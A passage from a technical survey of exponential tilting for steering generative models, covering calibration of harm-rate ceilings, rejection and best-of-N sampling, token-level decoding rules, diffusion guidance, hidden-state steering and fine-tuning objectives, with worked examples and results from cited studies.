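A sample may contain scores on only one side of the target even when the base model can produce scores on both sides. If the harm rate is 2%, a sample of 100 replies contains no harmful ones about 13% of the time. If the requirement is an exact harm rate of 0.5%, the target then lies outside the range of the sampled scores, and the procedure stops at step 3. If the requirement is a ceiling of 0.5%, the sample appears to satisfy it, so the procedure returns λ = 0 and leaves the harm rate at 2%, four times the limit. The second failure is worse because the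 procedure gives no warning. A sample of 100 replies with no harmful ones is consistent with a harm rate of nearly 3%. Supporting a ceiling of 0.5% with 95% confidence takes about 600 replies with no harmful ones.

With several scores, the target must lie inside the convex hull of the sampled points. Smith and colleagues also require the covariance matrix of the sampled scores to have full rank, so that no score is redundant within the sample. Two flags that differ only on rare outputs can be identical across a small sample, in which case λ is not unique.

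The hull condition becomes very hard to meet as the number of scores grows. Smith and colleagues tested this in a simulation where each coordinate of an output was positive half the time, independently of the others. They required each coordinate to be positive 80% of the time, which is easy for any one coordinate. With 100,000 samples, the calculation worked well for fewer than 10 constraints, but beyond 30 there was usually no solution.

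The likely reason is that the effective sample size shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. Each constraint adds 0.193 nats of KL divergence and divides the effective sample size by 1.36, so 100,000 samples have an effective size of about 4,600 with 10 constraints, about 10 with 30 and less than one with 40. A distribution that meets 40 such constraints must average 32 positive coordinates out of 40, but only about nine of the 100,000 samples have 32 or more. Those few would need much of the total weight, and the weighted average would also have to be 80% positive in each of the 40 coordinates.

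The same difficulty arose with real models. Smith and colleagues wanted two protein-design models, Genie2 and ESM3-open, to match natural proteins in the fractions of each structure made up of helices and strands, two common local shapes in a protein chain. They described the desired distribution with 99 flags, each equal to 1 if the helix and strand fractions were both below given cutoffs. With 2,500 samples the problem had no solution, and they had to use only 15 flags. The base models produce few proteins with many strands. If natural proteins sometimes fall between certain cutoffs and none of the samples do, no reweighting of the samples can match them.

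Statisticians knew about the hull condition long before generative models existed. Ravuri, Rey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods*, use it to diagnose image generators. They reweight a set of real images until its average features match the generator's. Images of a kind the generator never produces should then have weights near zero. To test this, they built artificial "generators" from a ten-class image collection, leaving out up to eight classes. The exponential weights revealed which classes were missing. The older method, empirical likelihood, minimises KL divergence with the arguments swapped, so it can't give any image zero weight. It reached the boundary of the hull after only a few classes were removed. Neither method has a solution when the target is outside the hull.

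A developer in this position can draw more samples or drop some constraints. A third option is to let the average miss the target slightly, by minimising

(E_q[S] − m)² + ρ · KL(q||p)

for some small ρ > 0. Smith and colleagues prove that the solution is again a tilt, the one for which m − μ(λ) = ρλ/2. With several scores, the squared gap is summed over the scores and the same equation holds for each. A unique solution exists even if the target lies outside the hull or some scores are redundant. In the four-score example with ρ = 0.1, λ is about −0.50 and the average is 0.225 instead of 0.20. As ρ shrinks, the miss shrinks in proportion, provided that the target was reachable to begin with. (Smith and colleagues use this objective mainly for training, where it removes the need to compute λ at all.)

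### Many prompts with several replies each

When a ceiling covers an average over prompts, every prompt has its own log-normaliser A_u(λ). The developer draws K prompts and I replies to each, and replaces the average of A_u(λ) with

(1/K) · Σ log( (1/I) · Σ exp(λs) ),

where the inner sum runs over the replies to one prompt and the outer sum over prompts. As in the exact problem, the weights sum to one within each prompt.

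The logarithm creates a bias here. The inner average is correct on average, but the log of a noisy average is on average too low, by roughly

( 1/(2I) ) · ( E[w²]/E[w]² − 1 ), with w = exp(λs).

The bias also exists for a single prompt, but there it is inversely proportional to the full sample size and much smaller than the random error. With many prompts, it shrinks only with the number of replies per prompt, so adding prompts reduces the random error but not the bias.

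The bias is zero at λ = 0 and grows as λ moves away from it. Since the dual subtracts this term, its sampled version is too high for strong tilts, and its peak moves outward. The estimated λ is therefore too large in magnitude. Suppose that every prompt has a harm rate of 30%, the target is 5% and there are so many prompts that random error is negligible:

| Replies per prompt | Estimated λ | Harm rate of the real model |
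|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none | – |
| 3 | −3.20 | 1.7% |
| 5 | −2.43 | 3.6% |
| 10 | −2.23 | 4.4% |
| 100 | −2.11 | 4.9% |
| Exact calculation | −2.10 | 5% |

With one reply per prompt, there is nothing to reweight, so the estimated harm rate stays at 30% for every λ. With two replies per prompt, both are harmful for 9% of prompts, so no λ can bring the estimated rate below 9%, however many prompts are used.

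Huang and colleagues observed this effect with a real model. They drew 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from a seven-billion-parameter model, Alpaca-7b-reproduced, and scored them with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then computed the dual variable ν for several required improvements in safety, using projected gradient descent, which moves ν along the estimated slope of the dual and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative. To estimate the slope, they weighted the replies within each prompt and averaged the weighted means over prompts. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased because of the nonlinearity.

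In experiments that varied the amount of data, the estimated tilt parameter stabilized at about 600 prompts, except for the smallest required improvements. With fewer than about 100 replies per prompt, the estimate was too high, especially when the required improvement was large. The researchers conclude that the number of replies matters more than the number of prompts. An overestimate makes the model safer than required but less helpful.

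On their evidence, a developer who can score 100,000 replies would do better with 1,000 prompts and 100 replies each than with 10,000 prompts and 10 replies each. This advice assumes that 1,000 prompts represent the users well. If most of the harm comes from one prompt in a thousand, a sample of that size contains about one such prompt and may well contain none. Sorting prompts into groups with separate ceilings helps only if the developer scores enough replies in each group, because each group has its own λ with its own error. For a group with a harm rate of 2% and only 100 scored replies, the standard error of λ is about 0.7, which is half the tilt needed to reduce the rate to 0.5%.

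## Sampling from the tilted distribution without retraining

Once λ is known, the model still draws its outputs from p. The simplest way to get outputs from q_λ without retraining the model is to discard some of its outputs.

### Rejection sampling

Suppose the score is never negative and the developer wants to lower its average, so λ is negative. The developer draws an output x from the base model and accepts it with probability exp(λS(x)), otherwise discarding it and drawing again. Each x is drawn with probability p(x) and then accepted with probability exp(λS(x)), so the accepted outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. The developer doesn't need to know the normaliser or the base model's probabilities.

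In the four-score example, with λ ≈ −0.602, the sampler accepts every reply that scores 0, 55% of those that score 1, 30% of those that score 2 and 16% of those that score 3. Overall it accepts about 84% of replies (the normaliser, 0.837), so each returned reply takes about 1.2 draws on average. After a rejection, the sampler has to draw again for the same prompt, because otherwise risky prompts would become rarer. The user has to wait until the classifier has scored a complete reply.

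Upward tilts require more draws from the base model per accepted reply. An acceptance probability cannot exceed 1, so when λ is positive the sampler has to divide exp(λS) by its largest possible value. In the four-score example, raising the average from 0.42 to 0.64 takes λ ≈ 0.341. The sampler always accepts only the replies that score 3. It accepts just 36% of those that score 0, which make up most of the base model's output, so its overall acceptance rate is 43%.

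For a harm flag, the acceptance rate has a simple form. Lowering the harm rate from h to m gives a rate of (1 − h)/(1 − m), and raising it from h to m gives h/m:

| Change in harm rate | Share accepted | Draws per returned reply |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 5% | 74% | 1.4 |
| 2% to 0.5% | 98% | 1.02 |
| 2% to 50% | 4% | 25 |
| 0.1% to 50% | 0.2% | 500 |

In each case, the expected number of draws is the maximum of q/p. This number is large only when the tilt moves probability to rare outputs, as in Khandait and colleagues' search for driving failures. If the score is unbounded in the direction of the tilt, q/p has no maximum and the method fails unless the score is clipped.

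### Weighted resampling and Markov chains

Weighted resampling avoids the need for a largest value. Draw N replies to a prompt, give each the weight exp(λs_i), and return one of them with probability proportional to its weight. The cost is always N draws, but the result is only approximately the tilt. For a prompt with a harm rate of 30%, λ = −2.10 should bring the rate down to 5%:

| Replies drawn per returned reply | Harm rate |
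|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 5 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 5.1% |

The excess over 5% corresponds to the bias in the dual when each prompt has only a few scored replies. Solving the dual with 10 replies per prompt gave λ = −2.23, which is too strong for an exact sampler but right for a developer who resamples from 10 replies, because λ was chosen to make the weighted average over sets of 10 equal the target. Calibration should therefore use the same number of replies per prompt as resampling.

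Mandal and colleagues studied how accurate these weights are when the base distribution is known only through the sample. For scores on a bounded range, they prove that the weighted sample is asymptotically minimax, which means that as the sample grows, no other estimate of the tilted distribution has a smaller worst-case chance of a large error. But the constants in their error bounds grow exponentially with the strength of the tilt.

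A Markov chain can also sample from the tilted distribution, without needing a maximum score. The chain keeps a current reply x, draws a new reply x′ from the base model, and switches to it with probability min(1, exp(λ(S(x′) − S(x)))). Under this rule, a case of Metropolis–Hastings, the unknown normaliser cancels and the chain's long-run distribution is exactly q_λ. The chain is slow when good replies are rare, so researchers have tried using gradients to propose small edits to a text. Du, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, examined three such samplers and found that none converges to its intended distribution. All three move the text through a continuous space of word vectors, and converting the result back to real words distorts the probabilities. In a toy language model with two words, one of the three came close to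 the target for some step sizes but never matched it. Adding the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance step to suitable proposals corrects this, and in their experiments the corrected samplers generally produced more fluent text that also followed the constraints better.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N drops the weights altogether. It draws N replies and returns the one with the best score, here the least harmful. For each reply x, let u(x) be the share of the base model's replies that are at least as harmful as x. If no two replies have the same score, best-of-N multiplies the probability of x by N · u(x)^(N−1), because x is returned when the other N − 1 draws are all worse. The log ratio is

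log N + (N − 1) · log u(x).

Best-of-N is therefore itself an exponential tilt, with log u as the score and N − 1 as the tilt parameter. The average of log u over returned replies is −1/N, which gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This is 0.19 nats for N = 2, 1.84 for N = 16 and 2.05 for N = 20. When replies can tie, the formula is an upper bound. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a bound and cites a proof by Beirami and colleagues.

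Best-of-N gives the same distribution as the tilt on S when log u is a linear function of S, meaning that the share of replies above each harm level falls exponentially. The four-score example comes close to this, as the shares of replies that score at least 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02. Best-of-2 has an average score of 0.100 and a KL divergence of 0.1435 nats, compared with 0.1434 nats for the tilt with the same average. The match is worse when scores are normally distributed. For N between 2 and 1,000, best-of-N then moves the average 91–94% as far as a tilt with the same KL divergence. It also narrows the distribution, whereas the tilt leaves the spread unchanged.

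Best-of-N sampling with a fixed N gives only widely spaced averages. In the example, N = 1 gives 0.42 and N = 2 gives 0.10. A developer can reach 0.20 by using best-of-2 for a random 69% of requests and a single draw for the rest. This gives a KL divergence of 0.059 nats, compared with 0.058 for the tilt.

A more serious difference is that best-of-N uses only the ranking of the replies. Classifier probabilities and logits give the same result, so the developer can't make the method account for two replies being almost equally safe. On the earlier prompt, 30% of replies were flat refusals with the lowest harm probability, 0.001, while ordinary answers scored only 0.02. Best-of-4 would still return a refusal 76% of the time.

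### The exact rule for the next token

Drawing whole replies and discarding most of them wastes computation when the first few words already indicate how safe a reply will be. Instead, we can look for the next-token probabilities that produce the tilted distribution over complete texts.

For a partial text y, define

W(y) = the base-model average of exp(λS(x)) over complete texts x that begin with y.

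Under the tilt, the probability that a text begins with y is the sum of p(x) · exp(λS(x)) / exp(A(λ)) over all such x, which equals p(y) · W(y) / exp(A(λ)). Dividing this quantity for y followed by token a by the same quantity for y gives the exact rule:

q(a | y) = p(a | y) · W(ya) / W(y).

The rule multiplies each token's probability by W(ya)/W(y), the expected value of exp(λS) after token a divided by the expected value before it. The new probabilities already sum to one, because W(y) is the average of W(ya) over next tokens. But W is hard to compute. Du and colleagues point out that these next-token probabilities are ratios of normalising constants, each a sum over every possible continuation.

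With a harm flag, the calculation reduces to a familiar quantity. If h(y) is the probability that the base model will finish y harmfully, then

W(y) = 1 − h(y) · (1 − exp(λ)).

A classifier that predicts h from partial text is therefore enough. This kind of predictor of the final average score is called a value function, and the developer can train one on the base model's completions.

With a graded score, the average is not enough. Suppose that a text starts with token A or token B, each half of the time. Texts that start with A always score 1. Those that start with B score 0 two-thirds of the time and 3 otherwise, so their average is also 1. Take λ = −1, and compare the exact tilt with a decoder that multiplies each token's probability by exp(λ × expected score):

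| Finished text | Base model | Exact tilt | Tilt on the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, score 1 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.500 |
| B, score 0 | 0.333 | 0.634 | 0.488 |
| B, score 3 | 0.167 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Average score | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The exact rule favours B because the decoder can still avoid the bad ending later. The second decoder leaves the first choice unchanged because the expected score is 1 after either token. Its output is not a tilted distribution for any λ, since the odds between scores 3 and 0 require λ = −1, while the odds between scores 1 and 0 require λ ≈ −0.38.

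The same thing happens with any scoring of partial text. Let f be a function that equals S on finished texts, and suppose a decoder multiplies p(a | y) by exp(λf(ya)) and rescales at every step. The probability of a finished text x is then proportional to

p(x) · exp(λS(x)) / product over steps of E[ exp(λ(f(ya) − f(y))) | y ].

The numerator is the tilt, but the product in the denominator depends on the partial texts generated along the way. Setting f(y) = log W(y)/λ makes every factor in that product 1 and recovers the exact rule. Using the harm classifier's score of the partial text as f does not recover it, even if the classifier is perfect on finished texts. The classifier is usually also unreliable on partial texts, since the opening of a warning can look like the opening of an instruction.

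Particle methods replace a learned W with parallel sampling. They extend many partial texts at once, periodically copying those with promising scores and dropping the others. They correct each surviving text's weight for the copying, so that its final weight depends only on exp(λS). As the number of texts grows, the weighted set approaches the tilted distribution even if the intermediate scores are inaccurate, though it then converges slowly.

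### Lagrangian Reward Augmentation

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), by Chittepu and colleagues, uses the same score, r − νc, in samplers that compare whole replies and in those that adjust each token. Here r is helpfulness, c is harm, and ν is the weight on harm, calibrated by solving the dual problem for a limit on average harm.

Their base models were Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, which they fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. They trained the reward and cost models on human preferences from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. To calibrate ν, they drew 20 replies to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts and used bisection. They repeated the bisection on 10,000 bootstrap resamples, which took about two minutes, and kept the 97.5th percentile of ν as a cautious estimate. This gave ν = 0.6 for Llama with a ceiling of −4 on the average cost, and ν = 2.0 for Qwen with a ceiling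 of 0.8.

Four decoders then used the score. Best-of-20 returned the reply with the highest r − νc. The other three chose among the 50 most likely next tokens at each step. ARGS scores partial replies with models trained on complete ones. PARGS trains models on partial replies, assuming that each has the same human label as the complete reply. CD-Q trains a value function to predict the final score.

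The researchers limit their claim that ν corresponds to the ceiling on average cost to methods that sample whole replies. They call the token-level versions a heuristic because those decoders do not follow the exact next-token rule. The correspondence is approximate even for best-of-20, because the dual describes a tilt of strength 1/β, whereas best-of-20 always takes the reply with the highest r − νc. Within a set of 20 replies, the two agree only as β goes to zero, when the tilt puts all its weight on that reply.

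In practice best-of-20 kept to the ceiling. The researchers varied it for Llama:

| Ceiling on average cost | ν | Average cost under best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The averages fall slightly below the ceiling until the ceiling nears the lowest reachable cost, where the penalty on harm rises sharply. Calibration also worked on Llama-3.1-8B. The formal guarantee adds little here because its error term grows exponentially with the size of the scores divided by β. If β and the bounds on reward, cost and ν are all 1, the guarantee with 20 replies per prompt allows an error of about 345 in a slope that can never be wrong by more than 2.

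On 1,024 test prompts scored by separate reward and cost models, best-of-20 with the calibrated ν had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Best-of-20 replies were very harmful with ν = 0, and with ν = 2 they were less helpful and only marginally safer. The three token-level decoders were more harmless than the base model but less helpful. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, performed better than all the other methods.

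GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its ratings of best-of-20 barely changed with ν. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other evaluators. That is plausible, but the ratings would also stay flat if a higher ν mainly selected for features that affect reward and cost models' scores but that other readers don't notice. This experiment therefore leaves the practical benefit of calibrating ν uncertain.

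### Filtering tokens by their chance of a safe ending

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tilt on each token with a cutoff. V is the probability that the base model will complete the partial reply safely. The decoder removes every next token that would leave V below a threshold c, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to one. The result is the next-token distribution closest to the base model's in KL divergence among those that give the removed tokens zero probability.

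Their aim is to avoid unnecessary interventions, meaning changes to replies that would have been safe anyway. A tilt alters the odds at almost every token, whereas the filter does nothing while all the options stay above c. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability P, the chance that the filter disturbs a reply that would have been safe is at most

( c / (1 − c) ) · ( (1 − P) / P ).

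For P = 0.95, this is 1.3% at c = 0.2, 5.3% at c = 0.5 and 21% at c = 0.8. The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, as the reply grows. Among replies that end safely, these odds stay constant on average, so Ville's inequality limits how often they can rise far above their starting value.

Einbinder and colleagues also prove that the filter never lowers the probability of a safe reply, and that this probability stays at or above c at every point the decoder can reach. If the value function V is exact, it is either 0 or 1 at the last token, so any positive threshold c blocks every unsafe ending. The exact filter therefore enforces a pointwise constraint, and c controls how early it intervenes. A developer cannot get a harm rate of exactly 5% by tuning c, except by exploiting errors in V.

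Errors in a learned V undermine the formula for unnecessary interventions, but the researchers restore a guarantee by choosing c on held-out safe replies. They also compare how these errors affect tilting and filtering. If V can be wrong by up to η, a decoder that tilts tokens by exp(λV) can differ from its intended next-token distribution by up to tanh(|λ|η/2) in total variation, which is 0.46 for λ = 10 and η = 0.1. The errors don't affect the filter if no token's value lies within η of c, but they can distort it more than the tilt when many values are that close. Across several datasets, the researchers report that the filter gives safer and more helpful outputs than the tilting decoders, and that these outputs are closer to the base model's.

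### Diffusion models and guidance

Image generators usually work by diffusion. They start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps. Each step uses the gradient of the log density of noisy images, which a network has learned. Steering the model requires the corresponding gradient for the tilted distribution.

Let x_t be a noisy image at step t. Adding noise to the base distribution gives a density p_t(x_t), and adding the same noise to the tilt gives q_t(x_t). Averaging over the clean images x that could have produced x_t gives

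q_t(x_t) = p_t(x_t) · E_p[ exp(λS(x)) | x_t ] / exp(A(λ)).

Taking logarithms and gradients removes the constant:

∇ log q_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log E_p[ exp(λS(x)) | x_t ].

The last term is the exact guidance. It contains the same average as the next-token rule, with a noisy image in place of a partial text, and is just as hard to compute.

Diffusion posterior sampling, a common method, uses λ∇S(D(x_t)) instead, where D(x_t) is the average of the clean images that could have produced x_t. It replaces the log of the average exponential with the average score, then replaces the average score with the score of the average image. Both replacements are harmless when the score is linear and the data are Gaussian. Otherwise they can be very inaccurate, especially early in sampling. If x_t could still become either a dark image or a light one, D(x_t) is a grey blend unlike the images the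 classifier was trained on. Mandal and colleagues say such guidance relies on heuristic approximations with limited theoretical support.

### Semantic noising

Karczewski and colleagues avoid the approximation for one class of scores, those that are linear in some set of features φ(x), such as an image's embedding. Suppose a model can generate x given a noisy measurement of its features,

z = τφ(x) + √τ · ε,

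where ε is standard Gaussian noise and τ sets the precision. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of x given z is

p(x | z) ∝ p(x) · exp( z · φ(x) − τ‖φ(x)‖²/2 ).

If all feature vectors have the same length, the second term in the exponent is constant, leaving an exponential tilt. To tilt by λS, where S = w · φ, the developer sets z = λw. The model needs one round of training with noisy features, after which the developer can freely choose the score and the strength of the tilt.

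They first applied this to MolGPT, which writes molecules as strings of characters, one token at a time. Using embeddings from a chemistry model, they steered six properties, including molecular weight and the number of rings. Because MolGPT gives exact probabilities, they could compare the steered output with the true tilt of the unsteered distribution. At moderate strengths, up to 1.5 on a scale where 1 means one unit of λ per standard deviation of the predicted property, the property moved 50–54% as far as it should have. The divergence from the true tilt was about half that of the unsteered model. A developer who computed λ from samples and steered a model this way would therefore get only about half of the intended change.

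One likely reason is that the steering inputs point in directions that did not occur in training, where every noisy embedding belonged to an actual molecule. The steered model still had a lower KL divergence at a given property value than models trained to take the desired value as input. Above moderate strengths, best-of-N sampling had an even lower KL divergence but needed extra draws. Matching the steered model's property change took a median of 8 draws at strength 2 and 58 at strength 5.

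Their second model generates an image and its embedding together by diffusion. Here the exact guidance for a linear score has a closed form. A noisy embedding already acts like a linear term in an exponent, so adding λS only shifts the input to the denoising network. The researchers raised a measure of aesthetic quality, the LAION score, on ImageNet photographs and compared methods at about the same score:

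| Method | LAION score | MUSIQ score | Precision | GPU-seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 4.71 | 4.18 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Semantic noising, λ = 3.5 | 5.37 | 4.73 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-16 | 5.41 | 4.63 | 0.60 | about 5 |
| Diffusion posterior sampling | 5.47 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 3.8 |
| 16 particles, scoring the average image | 5.34 | 4.56 | 0.64 | 5.4 |
| 16 particles, scoring the predicted embedding | 5.46 | 4.66 | 0.60 | 4.8 |

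MUSIQ is another aesthetic predictor, not used for steering. Precision is the share of images that resemble real ones of the same class. Diffusion posterior sampling reached the highest LAION score in the table but improved MUSIQ least, so much of its gain seems specific to the predictor used to steer it. The particle method that scored the average image got worse as the tilt grew stronger, and its LAION score fell to 5.17 at λ = 10, which is direct evidence that the score of an average image predicts the final score poorly.

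Up to λ = 3.5, the steered images matched the exact tilt in LAION score and precision. The researchers estimated the exact tilt by reweighting 1,024 unsteered images per class. At λ = 3.5 the effective sample size was down to 18, so they did not make the comparison at higher λ. At λ = 12, the LAION score rose to 5.81 and precision fell to 0.51. A particle method that scored the predicted embedding kept precision at 0.58 with almost the same LAION score.

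In an experiment with a third model, Kandinsky 2.2, the researchers tilted its outputs for a text prompt toward the style of a painting. At the best strength, only 48% of images clearly matched both the prompt and the painting, compared with 89% when they interpolated between the two embeddings. The tilted images tended either to keep the prompt or to reproduce the painting. This illustrates a risk of mean constraints, because a mixture like this can have the required average similarity and stay close to the base model in KL divergence even though few of its images are what the user wanted.

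### When shifting a hidden state is a tilt

Another way to steer a network is to add a vector to its hidden state, the list of numbers it computes before producing an output. At the last layer of a language model, this exactly tilts the next-token distribution. The probability of token a is proportional to exp(u_a · s), where s is the hidden state and u_a is a fixed vector for that token. Replacing s with s + αv multiplies each token's probability by exp(α u_a · v) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so u_a · v is the score and α is the tilt parameter.

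The equivalence does not extend to the whole reply. Each step has its own normaliser, so the probability of the finished text follows the path-dependent formula above. The sum of u_a · v over tokens also need not resemble a harm score. If the shift is applied at an earlier layer, even the single-token result fails in general, because later layers transform the shift nonlinearly.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, work out when shifting the hidden state tilts the output distribution in models that control robots from camera images and instructions. They assume the model chooses a whole sequence of actions b with probability proportional to μ(b) · exp(s · T(b)), where μ is a fixed distribution, s is the hidden state and T(b) is a list of features of the sequence. If a physical quantity, such as the robot's final position,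 equals v · T(b) for some vector v, then tilting by it adds αv · T(b) to the exponent, which is the same as moving the hidden state to s + αv. A developer who wants to change the expected value of that quantity can therefore shift the hidden state along v. Among policies of this form, this gives the one with the required expected value and the smallest KL divergence from the original.

They checked this in a simulated robot with 671 possible action sequences, built so that both conditions hold. Shifts of α = 4 and 8 moved the expected sideways position from 0 to 0.134 and 0.255, with KL divergences of 0.27 and 0.98 nats. The slope of the expected position with respect to α matched the variance of the position, as it must for a tilt. Even very large shifts could not move the average beyond 0.688, the most the available sequences allow.

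Jeong and colleagues then steered OpenVLA-OFT, a pretrained robot model, in a task with two mugs. Its final layers turn the hidden state into a single action sequence by a nonlinear function, so there is no distribution to tilt and no finite KL divergence to minimise once the actions change. The optimality result therefore does not apply. Instead, they took the gradient of a predicted quantity through those layers and moved the hidden state along it. The quantity changed steadily in the intended direction in 138 of 140 tests. Using the predictor's own direction, without the gradient through the final layers, gave at most three-quarters of the effect. When they applied the shift repeatedly for 2.4 seconds, the arm ended 9 cm from the white mug, compared with 11.8 cm without the shift and 20 cm with the shift reversed.

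## Training a model to match the tilted distribution

Sampling methods leave the base model unchanged but need extra computation for every reply. A developer can instead do the extra computation up front by training a new model π whose ordinary outputs follow the tilted distribution q_λ. Training starts from a copy of the base model and adjusts its parameters to reduce the KL divergence between π and q_λ. This divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so there are two versions, KL(π‖q_λ) and KL(q_λ‖π), and they lead to different training procedures.

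### Two training objectives

One option is to minimise KL(q_λ||π), which equals

E_{q_λ}[log q_λ(x)] − E_{q_λ}[log π(x)].

Only the second term depends on π. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the average log-probability that π gives to outputs from the tilt, which is ordinary supervised training on those outputs. The developer can collect them by rejection sampling, or can take N base-model outputs with scores s_i and maximise the weighted log-likelihood

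Σ exp(λs_i) · log π(x_i).

The other option is to minimise KL(π||q_λ). Since log q_λ = log p + λS − A(λ),

KL(π||q_λ) = KL(π||p) − λE_π[S] + A(λ).

The last term is constant, so this amounts to maximising λE_π[S] − KL(π||p), which is reward fine-tuning with reward λS and a KL penalty of weight 1. Training now samples outputs from π and makes each one more or less likely according to its reward and log(π/p).

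The second formula also lets the developer check training progress. The highest possible value of λE_π[S] − KL(π||p) is A(λ), which the developer already estimated while computing λ. The gap between A(λ) and the model's value is the model's KL divergence from the tilted distribution. In the four-score example, A(λ) is −0.178, so a model that reaches −0.198 is still 0.02 nats away.

### When the model cannot represent the tilt

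If π can match the tilt exactly, both objectives have the same solution. Otherwise, they fail in different ways. Suppose the tilt is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, with means −4 and +4 and standard deviation 1, while π can only be a single normal distribution.

Minimising KL(q_λ||π) gives a wide curve centred at 0, with a variance of 17, because this divergence is large when π gives very low probability to outputs that the tilt often produces. The curve puts 37% of its outputs between −2 and 2, where the tilt puts about 2%. Minimising KL(π||q_λ) gives a narrow curve that covers only one cluster, because this divergence increases a lot when π produces outputs that are rare under the tilt, but only a little when π leaves out some that are common. Leaving out the other cluster gives a divergence of only 0.69 nats. If the clusters are stories about women and stories about men,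 and the target is half of each, a model with the wide curve meets the target but writes many stories that belong to neither cluster, while a model with the narrow curve writes about only one gender.

A large language model is far more flexible than a normal distribution, so milder failures are more likely. In the four-score example, suppose that training can teach the model to avoid harmful replies in general but not to distinguish degrees of harm. Replies at scores 1, 2 and 3 then keep their original proportions, and the model can only change their total share:

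| Training objective | Share of harmful replies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact tilt (out of reach) | 16.4% | 0.200 |
| Minimise KL(q_λ\|\|π) | 16.4% | 0.229 |
| Minimise KL(π\|\|q_λ) | 15.6% | 0.218 |
| Meet the target directly | 14.3% | 0.200 |

Both objectives miss the target of 0.20, even though they use the correct λ and the model could meet the target. Each objective depends on the target only through λ, which is guaranteed to give the right average only for the exact tilt.

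### Adaptive training of GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues minimise KL(q_λ||π). Their main difficulty is that a tilt toward rare outputs leaves few useful examples among the base model's samples. Their algorithm, KL-adaptive distributional policy gradient, therefore draws its samples from a proposal distribution g that improves during training:

1. Set both π and g equal to the base model.
2. Draw outputs from g. For each output x, move the parameters of π in the direction that raises log π(x), by an amount proportional to p(x) · exp(λS(x)) / g(x).
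3. Estimate KL(q_λ||π) and KL(q_λ||g). If π is closer to the tilt than g is, replace g with the current π.
4. Return to step 2.

The weight in step 2 corrects for drawing samples from g instead of the tilted distribution. It leaves out the normaliser, which only changes the size of the steps.

They tested the method on a version of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of its biographies were about women, and its subjects were far more often athletes than scientists. Six training runs had these targets and results:

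| Run | Feature | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| 2 | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| 3 | Female | 7.4% | 50% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 17.5% | 100% | 92.9% |
| 4 | Female | 7.4% | 50% | 36.6% |
| | Art | 11.4% | 100% | 88.6% |
| 5 | Female | 7.4% | 50% | 37.7% |
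| | Business | 10.1% | 100% | 82.4% |
| 6 | Female | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |

(The paper's text gives slightly different values for a few entries, such as 35.6% for the first.)

Every feature moved in the right direction, but the increases fell well short of their targets. In the first run, the log-odds of a female subject rose by 1.98 of the required 2.53, or 78% of the way. In the second run, the log-odds of science rose 74% of the way to its target. Part of the shortfall may come from the loose tolerance in the search for λ. But that tolerance still requires a reweighted average above 40%, so the gap between 40% and the trained model's 36.7% must come from training.

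The proposal has to adapt because the base model rarely writes some of the biographies that the tilt makes much more likely. For example, only about 15 in 1,000 biographies from the base model are about scientists, and those 15 must carry 40% of the total weight. By the end of the second run, the trained model writes about 200 such biographies per 1,000, so its samples contain much more information about the biographies that the tilt makes more likely.

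Khalifa and colleagues also ran 17 experiments in which every text had to satisfy one rule, such as containing the word "Paris" or passing a sentiment classifier. Their method ended closer to the intended distribution than three reward-based baselines did, and it produced more varied text. After 30,000 steps, however, the share of texts that satisfied the rule was still below 100% and rising.

One of those baselines maximised a reward minus a KL penalty, so its optimum was in theory also a tilt. When the rule was to write "very positive" text, two sentences made up almost 8,000 of its 10,000 samples, and one of them accounted for 44%. Tilting on a flag doesn't change the relative odds of the texts that pass. The most frequent sentence could therefore make up 44% of the tilted outputs only if it already made up at least 44% of the base model's very positive texts, which is implausible. Training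 evidently ended far from the optimum. The model collapsed as in the two-cluster example, although a flexible model should have been able to avoid this.

Later researchers varied the divergence and the type of model. According to Smith and colleagues, the method in a 2023 follow-up by Go and co-authors can minimise any f-divergence between the trained model and the target distribution, including KL divergence in either order, but it removed less than half of the violation of its mean constraints. A 2024 method by Shen and co-authors uses optimal transport to balance the classes in text-to-image diffusion models, but also fell short of the desired proportions.

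### Putting the target back into the loss

Smith and colleagues compare two losses. Their reward loss is KL(π||q_λ), with λ estimated from base-model samples. Their relax loss is the squared-gap objective that allows a small miss, and it does not use λ at all:

(E_π[S] − m)² + ρ · KL(π||p).

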